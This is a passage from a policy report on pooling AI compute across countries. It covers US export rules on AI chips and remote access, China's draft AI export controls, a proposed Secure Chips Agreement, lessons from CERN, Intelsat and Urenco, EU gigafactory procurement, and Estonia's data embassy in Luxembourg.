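| Country cap with government assurances | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| One national trusted operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

These conversions match those published at the time. The White House equated the small-order limit with roughly 1,700 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the country cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The cap was a total for the three years, and newer chips would have used it up faster because they score more points.

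The last row of the table shows that by 2027 a single trusted operator could have held more than six times as many chips in a country as all the unvetted buyers there combined. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that trusted operators' chips did not count against the country cap. BIS used the low cap to push operators into applying for trusted status, which required strict cybersecurity, background checks on staff and supply-chain security. The rule thus put into law the supporters' argument for offering chips in return for security measures.

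Companies from the United States and its 18 partners could obtain a separate status that let them build around the world under one authorisation. Each company with this status could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million H100s could put 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in each country, so it would need at least four countries to reach that total. A middle-group country that wanted a 100,000-chip site under this status needed a company that owned more than 1.4 million chips.

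BIS meant the country cap to keep the middle group just below the frontier. The arithmetic makes this doubtful. If a country put its whole allocation into one site and the chips averaged 40% of top speed, then

time to reach 10^26 FLOP = 10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 million seconds, or 58 days.

In January 2025 that would have been a frontier training run. The cap could hold a country back only if its chips were scattered among many owners or if the frontier moved on quickly. BIS expected the frontier to move quickly, and set the trusted operators' limits about a year behind the clusters it thought the leading developers would need.

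The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished, or "closed", model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best published one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. Customers anywhere could still have used the models online. The control also covered models that foreign developers trained abroad on American-designed chips, so the US government could have restricted the export of a model that no American had worked on.

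The groups divided the European Union's single market. Ten member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, were among the 18 partners, and the other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were not. If a German company had built a shared site in Germany with Polish partners, it could have imported the chips without a licence, but only after certifying that it would not rent out enough computing power to train a closed model of 10^26 FLOP to companies from outside the favoured group. A Polish partner that paid for a fifth of the site would still have needed American permission to train a large model on it. If the partners had trained one together, BIS would by default have refused permission to send a copy to Warsaw. The European Commission protested as soon as the rule appeared.

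The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department said the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to a second tier. Opposition to the country tiers ended the plan before anyone could learn whether its security conditions worked. A list of trusted operators that did not rank countries might have caused less offence, though operators from some countries would still have found it easier to qualify.

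### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

The Diffusion Rule's successor focuses less on how many chips a country has than on who uses them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling cloud computing was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

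BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows that gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points, or about 758 H100s. BIS will decide on applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

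The threshold applies to linked data centres combined, so partners in a shared project who connect several national sites to balance workloads may have a single allowance of 758 H100s between them. The rule also covers later changes of use. A site that bought its chips for local universities would need a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, and existing suppliers of such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The public can comment until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how sites are added up to be among the most disputed points.

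In the same document, BIS formally completed the repeal of the Diffusion Rule, which ended the EU's division into two tiers and the control on model weights. Restrictions within Europe now depend on who owns the customer. Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Sweden, but its parent, Geely, is Chinese. On a plain reading of the current rule, a European gigafactory would need American permission to give Volvo more than 758 H100s' worth of computing power for training driving software, while BMW would face no such limit. The operator would have to trace the ownership of every large customer, which is more than an ordinary cloud contract requires.

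BIS added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but exempted American companies there as long as the exporter files reports. A data centre that several Southeast Asian governments own together would need a licence for its chips, while an American cloud company in the same country would not. That gives the partners a strong reason to let an American company own the hardware and to rent from it, but they would lose much of the control that joint ownership was supposed to provide. They also have to worry about each other's conduct, because BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licences. If the host's customs officers were lax, every partner could lose access to the next generation of chips.

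### China's draft controls

China is now a supplier too, mostly of models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, AI agents for defence and critical infrastructure, and some methods of designing stacked AI chips. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the restrictions could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that parameter threshold.

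China's draft resembles the American control on model weights that BIS has just repealed. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would cover installing a restricted model on servers overseas but not using it over the internet. Both governments wrote rules that let foreigners buy a model's answers as long as the model stayed under control. China's plan also leaves room for open publication. ChinaTechNews reports in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

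The difference between using a model and installing it matters for a regional data centre, because partners who want to keep their citizens' data on their own machines need the model on those machines too. Installing a large unpublished Chinese model could require a licence from the Chinese government. If China had bad relations with one of the partners, the others might have to give up the model or exclude that partner.

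A project could also deal with both suppliers at once by running a Chinese model on American chips. If the local operator runs the model for local customers, the American rule on remote access probably does not apply, because no Chinese company is using the chips. If the Chinese developer rents the machines to run its own service, the rule applies above the 758-chip threshold. The two arrangements may look the same to users, so the partners should decide which one they want before signing with either supplier.

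### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a new club of chip suppliers. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 as a declaration on securing the supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign. The European Commission signed for the whole EU on 25 June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

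The declaration states shared aims but is not a control regime like CoCom, and it gives members no veto over each other's sales. Signing it does not guarantee a supply of chips. Singapore was one of the first members, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion. The declaration also does not require exclusive loyalty. Kazakhstan joined on the same day as the EU and three weeks later became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai.

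The EU's signature still helps its gigafactories because the EU represents all 27 members. It gives the Commission a forum to argue that the United States should treat the Union as a single export destination. In return, the Commission could offer access to ASML's machines, which the chip industry depends on. But it would need the Dutch government's agreement, because national governments issue the export licences under the EU's common rules for dual-use goods.

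### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would turn these national controls into a common system with published criteria. It is modeled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows members to export nuclear material and processing equipment only if IAEA safeguards apply. Members of the chip agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not comply with the safeguards of the proposed International AI Agency. A country that came back into compliance could buy them again. The agreement would not restrict ordinary electronics. Belfield cites an estimate that the chips it covers are less than 1% of all high-end chips.

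Belfield would build it in four steps.

1. Chip makers and large buyers report sales and transfers to a registry, and each chip gets a unique identity. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a record of each chip's movements, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips carry security features, which might confirm their location, limit how many can work together, or require several parties to approve a use.
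4. Members withhold chips from countries that stay outside the International AI Agency.

The first two steps would help a shared data centre even if the last were never taken. A common registry would give inspectors the sellers' records they need to check a site's own accounts.

Belfield expects members to join partly to protect the developers they regulate from losing business to a "compute haven", a country that attracts data centres with lax rules. Countries without chip makers would join to keep their supply of chips.

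The objections to the agreement resemble those made to controls on nuclear trade. Controls encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips, although Belfield replies that existing export controls already do both. A system that allows only some countries to have a technology will look arrogant to the rest, and Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent it. China could see the agreement as another hostile act. Belfield replies that the current controls exclude China outright, while the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

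That answer depends on how the suppliers make decisions. The five main suppliers are the United States and four governments that depend on it for their security, and a Chinese application would test whether they could approve a country that Washington wanted to exclude. Requiring unanimity would give the United States a veto. Majority voting would formally avoid that, but BIS could still refuse a licence under American law, as it can now. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has had a similar problem for decades, although China and Russia are members and have vetoes too.

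Published criteria would help a project whose members have unequal access to chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, Poland could do little to leave the middle group except negotiate with the US government. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, it would know which rules to adopt, and because the AI Act already applies across the EU, the agency could plausibly certify the Union as a whole. In Southeast Asia, each government would have to qualify separately. The partners might put the data center in the first country to obtain a certificate and let the others work remotely. That would recreate the gap that BIS has just tried to close, so the agreement would need its own rule on remote use. The partners would also need to decide what happens to the computing time of a member that fails to qualify.

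## Joint ownership and joint purchase of computing power

Governments that jointly own a data centre or buy its computing time can put most of their rules, including auditors' right to enter the building, into one contract. They can also agree beforehand what happens to a partner's computing time if that partner breaks the rules or the United States cuts off its supply of new chips.

There is also an economic case for pooling. A country with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days if its chips averaged 40% of their top speed. Seven such countries that combined their 70,000 chips at one site could finish the same run in about four days, or train a model with seven times the compute in 29 days. Few governments can afford a site that size alone, and one large order is more likely than seven small ones to get a good price and early delivery.

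Countries that jointly own computing infrastructure decide who runs the machines, but they bear the loss as the chips age and lose value. If they jointly buy computing time instead, the operator bears that loss, but the countries have only the rights in their contract. Under either arrangement, the chips are subject to the supplier's export conditions.

### CERN, Intelsat and Urenco

Supporters of pooling usually point to one of three earlier ventures. CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Intelsat ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites and belonged to its member countries until they privatised it in 2001. Urenco, a company supervised by the British, Dutch and German governments, enriches uranium for nuclear power stations.

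| | CERN | Intelsat | Urenco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per member state | On the board, by investment share, with a cap of 40% for any one member | Unanimity among the three governments |
| Money | Members pay according to national income | Members invested according to their use of the satellites and earned a return | Two governments and two German energy companies own the shares; customers pay for enrichment |
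| Access to technology | CERN publishes its results | Members and non-members could use the satellites | Governments keep the centrifuge designs secret; customers get only the service |
| Exit | A member may leave after giving notice | A member could leave and settle its investment | A change of owner needs the governments' consent |

CERN's member states have had equal votes since 1954, although Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and the smallest members pay very little. Equal votes are easier to accept when nobody can make much money from the results. CERN's founding convention bars "work for military requirements" and requires CERN to make its findings generally available. A shared AI project could not simply copy the rule on sharing findings, because a powerful model's published weights may help a rival or a criminal as much as a partner.

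CERN is also slow. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beams circulated in 2008. Epoch AI estimates that a leading AI chip stays in frontier training for about four years, so three generations of chips would have dropped out of use there in that time. The comparison is a little unfair because CERN had to invent much of its machine, while a data centre can buy most of its equipment ready-made.

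Intelsat moved faster, putting its first satellite in orbit within eight months of the temporary agreements that eleven countries signed in August 1964. This was largely because Comsat, the American member, had already ordered the satellite. Comsat began with 61% of the investment and the votes, but important decisions required 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than it held, so it always needed support from other members to pass them. The permanent agreements of 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the satellites, and by the 1990s the American share had fallen to about a fifth.

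Tying investment to use would suit a shared data centre in one respect, because a country that took 30% of the computing time would pay for 30% of the site and have 30% of the votes. But Intelsat's telephone traffic grew fairly steadily, whereas a country might use half the chips for a big training run one year and almost none the next. Partners who copied Intelsat would have to average use over several years, or voting shares would change sharply with each training run.

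The United States also had influence over Intelsat's members outside its board, because for years it had the only rockets available to them. In the early 1970s it agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, only if the two countries did not use it commercially in competition with Intelsat. Europe responded by developing its own rocket, Ariane. European members of an AI venture that relied on American chips would depend on the United States in much the same way, and would find it harder to develop their own chips than it was to develop Ariane.

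Urenco is the closest precedent for protecting a dangerous technology while selling what it produces. Under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in 1970, officials from the three governments must agree on matters such as transfers of centrifuge technology. When Urenco opened a plant in the United States, the centrifuges arrived as "black boxes", which gave the Americans access to the enriched uranium but not to the designs. A shared data centre could do the same with a jointly trained model by letting partners use it over the internet while keeping the weights in one secure place.

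Requiring unanimity has made Urenco's governments careful, but it has also caused some friction. In the late 1970s a contract to supply Brazil met opposition in the Dutch parliament, which wanted stronger safeguards on plutonium, and the dispute strained relations among the partners. Urenco's secrecy has also failed at least once. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s and used them in its bomb programme. Khan still needed suppliers and years of engineering to make use of the designs, whereas someone who copied a model's weights would need only suitable chips to run it.

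### A CERN or an Intelsat for AI

People have used "CERN for AI" to describe very different plans. In 2017, the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an international laboratory that would pursue AI research as a public good. In 2023, Ho and colleagues described a joint safety laboratory with enough computing power and access to advanced models to do work that universities cannot. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further that year, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only organisation allowed to build the most advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else.

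The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a more conventional European plan in 2025, *Building CERN for AI*. The proposed laboratory would develop trustworthy AI with its own staff and computing power. Europe would lead it, and countries such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada could join as partners. The think tank estimated that it would cost about €30–35 billion over the first three years. The European Commission also compared its gigafactories to a CERN for AI when it announced them in February 2025, although companies will own them, whereas CERN belongs to its member states.

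William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed the other model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which considers how the United States might share a project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Under an Intelsat-like agreement, the United States would lead the project and have the largest vote, and other countries would invest in return for a say in decisions and a share of the benefits. This arrangement is more attractive to the American government than equal votes would be, and it also appeals to allies that would realistically have no say otherwise. Temporary agreements, like Intelsat's in 1964, would let the partners begin before they had settled the permanent terms.

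Cost is the most obvious objection to all of these plans. CERN runs on a little over 1 billion Swiss francs a year, and a single gigafactory should cost at least €4–5 billion, not including replacement chips. But the cost is also an argument for pooling, because a fifth of a frontier site is easier for a country to afford than a whole one.

A joint laboratory also needs people and models that companies already have. Ho and colleagues warned that it might draw safety researchers away from developers of the most advanced systems, where they could do more good, and that those developers might refuse it access to their models. These problems are smaller for a shared data centre because it can rent its chips to researchers wherever they work.

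The objection about power is harder to answer. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, 2024) argues that merging the leading projects would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Several competing developers can check one another, and customers can leave a bad one. Giving member governments votes would help only if they could see what the project was doing and had enough votes to stop it. With a 61% American share of Intelsat, the other members could have blocked a formal decision but not a secret one. The objection is strong against MAGIC, which would have no competitors by design, but weak against a data centre that is one of many.

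### How governments will buy from the gigafactories

The EU's gigafactories combine public purchasing with private ownership. Their legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since January. It gave new powers to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, through which the EU and European countries buy and share supercomputers. EuroHPC could pay for part of the hardware and own that part for at least five years, or it could promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. In answers to questions before the tender, EuroHPC said it expected to let bidders choose.

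It then decided on purchase. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), dated 28 July, sets out a process with five steps:

1. EuroHPC and national authorities sign a joint procurement agreement, in which countries commit money before they know who will bid.
2. Groups of companies and public bodies, called consortia, submit plans. Independent experts help to score them, and EuroHPC's Governing Board ranks the winners.
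3. EuroHPC signs a 6.5-year framework contract with each winner, on behalf of all the public buyers, together with a first order for computing time.
4. The consortium has up to 18 months to open the site. Payments start only after a technical audit and continue for five years.
5. Further orders pay for an expansion, if the EU's next long-term budget provides the money. The consortium then has up to 12 months to install the extra chips.

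This protects taxpayers from paying for a building that never opens, but it also means the governments will own none of the chips. If EuroHPC had bought part of the hardware and later transferred it to the consortium, the Regulation would have given EuroHPC extra computing time in exchange for the remaining value of its share. A customer has no hardware to exchange after five years, although the chips may not be worth much by then.

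National governments give up some control over which projects they fund. A country that commits money must pay if a project wins on its territory, but it may not choose the project. According to the EuroHPC answers, this keeps the money from counting as a national subsidy to a favoured company. Governments still vote on the final list through the Governing Board, where the Union holds half the votes. Approval requires the support of the Union and at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of the participating states' population.

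Public buyers will get managed services rather than bare machines. At a medium-sized gigafactory, half of the first order is for platforms where researchers and companies can develop models, and half is for ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and small companies. At a large one, the split is 60 to 40. The Union's computing time is free for public bodies, EU-funded research and the innovation work of smaller companies. EuroHPC may also hold a competition for free time to train advanced open models.

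The consortium makes a weaker promise for very large training runs. Public buyers can ask for a single block of chips, but the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide one. If the public share of a 40,000-chip site were a third, a European developer using that share continuously at 40% of top speed would need 217 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, compared with 72 days using the whole site. Partners in other shared projects who want to train large models should make block booking a contractual right.

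### The numbers

The tender provides for four medium and three large projects. Chip counts are in H100-equivalents, and a consortium may use any suitable chip.

| For each project | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
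| National money | At least the same as the EU's | At least the same as the EU's |
| Minimum power for computing equipment after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |

EuroHPC's benchmark for size is JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. A gigafactory must have three to four times as many. All seven together would have at least 600,000 after expansion, about 4% of the 15 million that Epoch AI estimated worldwide in January 2026. At opening they would have 220,000, or 1.5% of that estimate, though the world total will have grown a great deal by then.

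The EU has €1 billion in total for the first phase of the seven projects. The other €4 billion depends on negotiations over its 2028–2034 budget. If national contributions match the EU's, public funding could reach €10 billion. EuroHPC JU expects private investors to add more than €20 billion (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

A second limit applies to the EU's money, which may not exceed 17% of what a project spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €200 million in the first phase, a large project must therefore spend at least

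€200 million ÷ 0.17 = €1.18 billion

on equipment. To receive the full €1 billion over both phases, it must spend €5.9 billion. EuroHPC estimates the total investment in a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more, including the building. Even if a €5 billion project spent everything on equipment, 17% would be €850 million. Large projects could thus hit the percentage limit before they reached the billion that the headlines mention.

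The national contribution normally matches the EU's, which brings public support to at most 34% of the equipment cost. A government that wants to spend more has to comply with EU subsidy rules. The consortium pays for the building and the running costs, and has to find private customers for most of its capacity.

### Sites in several countries

A gigafactory may have one site in each of several member states. The tender requires them to operate as a single business with a single technical system, and at least one site must have 75,000 chips after expansion. Smaller sites need fast links to a full-sized one and must serve a real function, such as providing backup or sharing the workload. A government therefore cannot attach an unrelated national data centre to a neighbour's bid.

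One of the tender's examples is a project with 75,000 chips in one country and 50,000 in another. It counts as large because the total of 125,000 exceeds the 100,000 minimum and the main site is big enough by itself. In a separate example, two countries split the €200 million of national funding for the first phase, with one paying €120 million and the other €80 million.

The two examples fit together. When only one site is full-sized, the EU divides its money by the number of chips:

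- main site: 75,000 ÷ 125,000 × €200 million = €120 million
- second site: 50,000 ÷ 125,000 × €200 million = €80 million

If the chips installed in the first phase were in the same proportion, each country would exactly match the EU's spending at the site it hosts. According to EuroHPC's earlier answers, each host supports the site on its territory and owes nothing for the others. That should make it easier to persuade national parliaments to accept the agreement.

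The rule changes abruptly when the second site reaches full size, because the EU then buys equally from both. If a project had 150,000 chips in one country and just under 75,000 in the other, the larger site would get about €533 million of an €800 million expansion budget. A few more chips at the smaller site would cut that to €400 million. The larger host would therefore have good reason to want its partner to stop at 74,000, which conflicts with the programme's aim of expanding Europe's computing capacity.

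The tender makes members of a joint bid jointly liable for the whole contract, so EuroHPC could pursue one of them for another's failure. Under the Regulation, however, each host company is separately liable for the EU money it receives, and the consortium agreement has to divide the remaining liabilities. Companies that bid across borders will want to agree on that division before they sign, particularly for the case where one site opens late and delays the audit of the whole project.

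### Who controls a gigafactory

Four bodies share control of each project.

| Body | Who it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Companies, public bodies and investors, or a new company that they set up | Finances, builds and owns the gigafactory |
| Coordinator | A company or public body based in the EU and under European control | Leads the consortium and signs its contracts |
| Hosting entity | A legal entity established in a member state | Operates the site and its services |
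| Public Governance Body | The Commission and the countries that fund the project | Approves sensitive customers and major changes |

The test of European control over the coordinator considers shareholdings as well as special voting rights, board seats, and commercial or financial ties that give an outsider decisive influence. The coordinator could fail the test if an American minority shareholder was also its main lender and could dictate its decisions.

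The definition of the hosting entity has no similar test. On a plain reading, the European subsidiary of a foreign company could operate a site, though evaluators also score bids on how well they protect the infrastructure from foreign law and foreign access. The choice of operator matters because its staff, or the coordinator's, will hold the administrator passwords.

The Public Governance Body must approve in advance any change of ultimate ownership or control of the gigafactory, major financial restructuring, removal of critical assets from the EU, or significant change in the site's purpose. It must also approve access agreements with foreign customers that might raise security concerns. A purchaser of computing time would not usually have these powers. Although the body does not run the gigafactory, they give the governments some of the control they would have had as owners.

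The contract for each site will set out how the body works. When EuroHPC's Governing Board decides matters about the body, countries vote in proportion to the money they have committed to that gigafactory, and a decision needs 75% of all votes, including those of absent members. Suppose the Union has half the votes, as it does when the Board selects projects. The countries that paid €120 million and €80 million would then have 30% and 20%. The Union and the larger contributor could pass a decision with 80%, but the Union and the smaller contributor would have only 70%, so of the two countries only the larger contributor would have a veto.

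This is close to Intelsat's system of allocating votes by investment. A small country that wanted a veto over, say, military customers would have to negotiate for one in the contract, like the one the Netherlands has under Urenco's unanimity rule.

### Foreign partners and users

The Regulation lets EuroHPC sign cooperation agreements with non-EU countries on joining consortia and using the gigafactories. The tender counts many existing arrangements as cooperation agreements, including digital partnerships, trade and technology councils and the American-led Pax Silica initiative. It also admits companies from any OECD country. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) names the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India among the countries whose companies may take part, and presents opening the gigafactories to outside countries as a way to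 attract capital.

Foreign companies can therefore invest in a consortium and supply it, but they cannot lead it. The consortium may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. These limits apply for the life of the contract, so a European coordinator cannot sell itself to a foreign buyer after winning the bid.

Each gigafactory also has to screen all its users, including the customers of any cloud company that rents chips there. The cloud company will have to either tell the operator something about these customers or carry out checks that the operator can trust. If the chips are American, a customer could pass the European check and still fail the American check on Chinese ownership.

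### American chips and foreign cloud companies

Critics doubt that these measures will make Europe independent. Stan points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) that only about €1 billion is committed and that the chips remain American. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the consortia, following the EU's trade deal with the United States. These letters may help with deliveries, but they do not bind the American office that grants the export licences.

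The tender aims to reduce dependence on non-European technology gradually. Bidders may propose European chips for the expansion if they consider the chips good enough. They must also present a plan to have European-controlled software running by the fourth year after opening. Software is the more realistic aim because open-source alternatives already exist for much of it. The Regulation also lets EuroHPC negotiate framework contracts for chips that every consortium could use, which would let seven separate projects bargain as one large buyer.

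A second complaint concerns the customers. In March, before the tender, EAIF's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter from national AI associations, called for safeguards on who could join consortia and priority for European users. The tender's rules on coordinators partly met this demand. But the tender also allows foreign cloud companies to become anchor customers, large customers whose early commitments help a project raise money. These companies may run their share of the chips independently, and the services they sell need not meet the gigafactory's conditions on sovereignty and on keeping data in the EU.

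An American cloud company could rent half of a gigafactory and sell its usual services from it. The operator would still have to screen the final users and prevent leaks between that half and the rest of the site. EuroHPC justifies this on the grounds that large cloud companies can make a site commercially viable in its first years, and the consortium must have a plan with dates for widening its customer base. Public money covers at most about a third of the equipment, so customers have to take up the rest, and few European companies could commit to tens of thousands of chips years in advance.

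Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) accurately describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand for what the tender calls a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Under this arrangement, governments will get protected computing time for their own users and a veto over some foreign customers, but the data centre will not be sovereign in any strict sense if most of its capacity runs a foreign company's services on foreign chips. A small site that governments owned outright would give them more independence but less computing power for the same public money.

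### Bids up to December 2026

Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* reports 76 preliminary proposals from 16 countries in 2025, when the European Commission planned only four or five gigafactories. Poland was already seeking to bid jointly with the Baltic states.

Binding offers have taken longer. The first deadline was 12 November 2026, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had extended it to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids by then is weak evidence about demand, because companies rarely submit an offer of this size three weeks early. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium projects to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money. At the end of November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía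 la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported a further extension for large projects, to 30 December, to give bidders more time.

The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Construction would take 18 months, so the first sites would open in the second half of 2028. El Derecho reports that 18 member states are taking part in the joint purchase. Spain is preparing a bid for a large project with the Catalan government, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

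*Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes the most ambitious cross-border bid, made by Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton. The bid covers sites at Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, with a fourth planned in Sweden. None of these countries is on Agence Europe's list of those supporting large projects (Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain), so the group will presumably bid for a medium one.

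Even a medium project needs 75,000 chips at one site. If Oulu had them and the other three sites had 10,000 each, Oulu would receive about €71 million of the EU's first €100 million, and the others less than €10 million each. If each country matched the EU's spending at its own site, and the Public Governance Body copied the Governing Board's voting weights, the Commission and Finland would together have 86% of the votes. They could approve a controversial foreign customer even if Estonia, Latvia and Sweden objected.

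## Host-country agreements and digital embassies

Partners who expect to be outvoted in a joint project can ask for protections that the other partners can't vote to remove. One such protection is a host-country agreement, in which the host state promises not to use some of its normal powers over a guest's machines and data. Digital embassies, also called data embassies, depend on such an agreement.

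Data embassies are attractive mainly because neither country has to change its own rules. The law firm Reed Smith contrasts them with "trusted data corridors", in which a group of countries align their privacy rules so that data can move freely among them. Alignment is slow even between close partners. The EU took more than four years to agree on its General Data Protection Regulation, and companies then had two years to prepare for it. By contrast, Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty on Estonia's data embassy seven months after their first memorandum on the subject.

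If each guest country's law applies to its own machines, a site with ten guests may have to work under ten legal systems, and its operator must keep the guests' machines separate. This approach also suits stored data better than jointly trained models, because a model's weights are derived from all the partners' data and no single country's law obviously governs them.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

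Estonia runs most of its public services online, and after large cyberattacks in 2007 it wanted a copy of its essential records abroad. It tried Microsoft's public cloud in 2014, but the service did not give it enough control, Euronews (2019) reported. Luxembourg could offer state-owned, highly fault-tolerant data centres, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*. GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg* describes a plan to store ten "priority databases" there, including the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents. In 2019 Estonia was paying Luxembourg €200,000–300,000 a year.

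Estonia and Luxembourg signed their agreement on 20 June 2017. The text appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), Luxembourg's bill to approve the agreement. Estonia leases a dedicated space from Luxembourg and owns the machines inside.

Luxembourg's police, courts and officials may not enter the space without Estonia's approval, and nobody may search or seize the equipment or the data. The agreement treats the data as Estonian state archives but gives individual staff no immunity. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.

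Luxembourg's explanatory notes to its agreement with Estonia state that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to it, although Siim Sikkut, the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". No article of the agreement states that Estonian law applies in the space. International and EU law govern the agreement, with Luxembourg's law filling gaps, and Estonia's protection comes from Luxembourg's promise not to enforce its powers there. That is enough for a backup that only Estonia uses. A shared data centre with paying customers also needs rules on whose law applies to a customer's contract or a data leak, because immunity from search does not settle that.

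In a fire or another emergency that endangers safety and needs immediate action, Luxembourg may presume that Estonia agrees to entry. This clearly covers the fire brigade, but it is much less clear that it would cover a minister who believed a model in training was dangerous. An agreement on an AI site should therefore address that case explicitly.

Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own, a standard the explanatory notes equate with NATO's for physical security. If communications fail, the data centre gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission. The agreement has no similar clause on electricity. This omission matters little for a room of government servers, but an electricity clause would be one of the most important terms for a large AI site.

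If the governments cannot settle a dispute by negotiation, it goes to three arbitrators. Each government appoints one, and those two choose the third, who comes from another country and presides. If either government fails to appoint an arbitrator, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do it. The arbitrators' decision is final.

Either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, it must protect them as it does its own archives and release them only to a legal representative of Estonia. This clause could matter if a foreign power occupied Estonia. Two years is ample time to move ten databases. A leading AI chip typically remains in frontier training for 3.9 years, about twice the notice period, so a departing guest country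 would still get considerable use from its chips, though it might need American permission to take them elsewhere.

Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg is an easy case because both countries belong to the EU and NATO. Monaco, which signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, is also small and on friendly terms with Luxembourg.

### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

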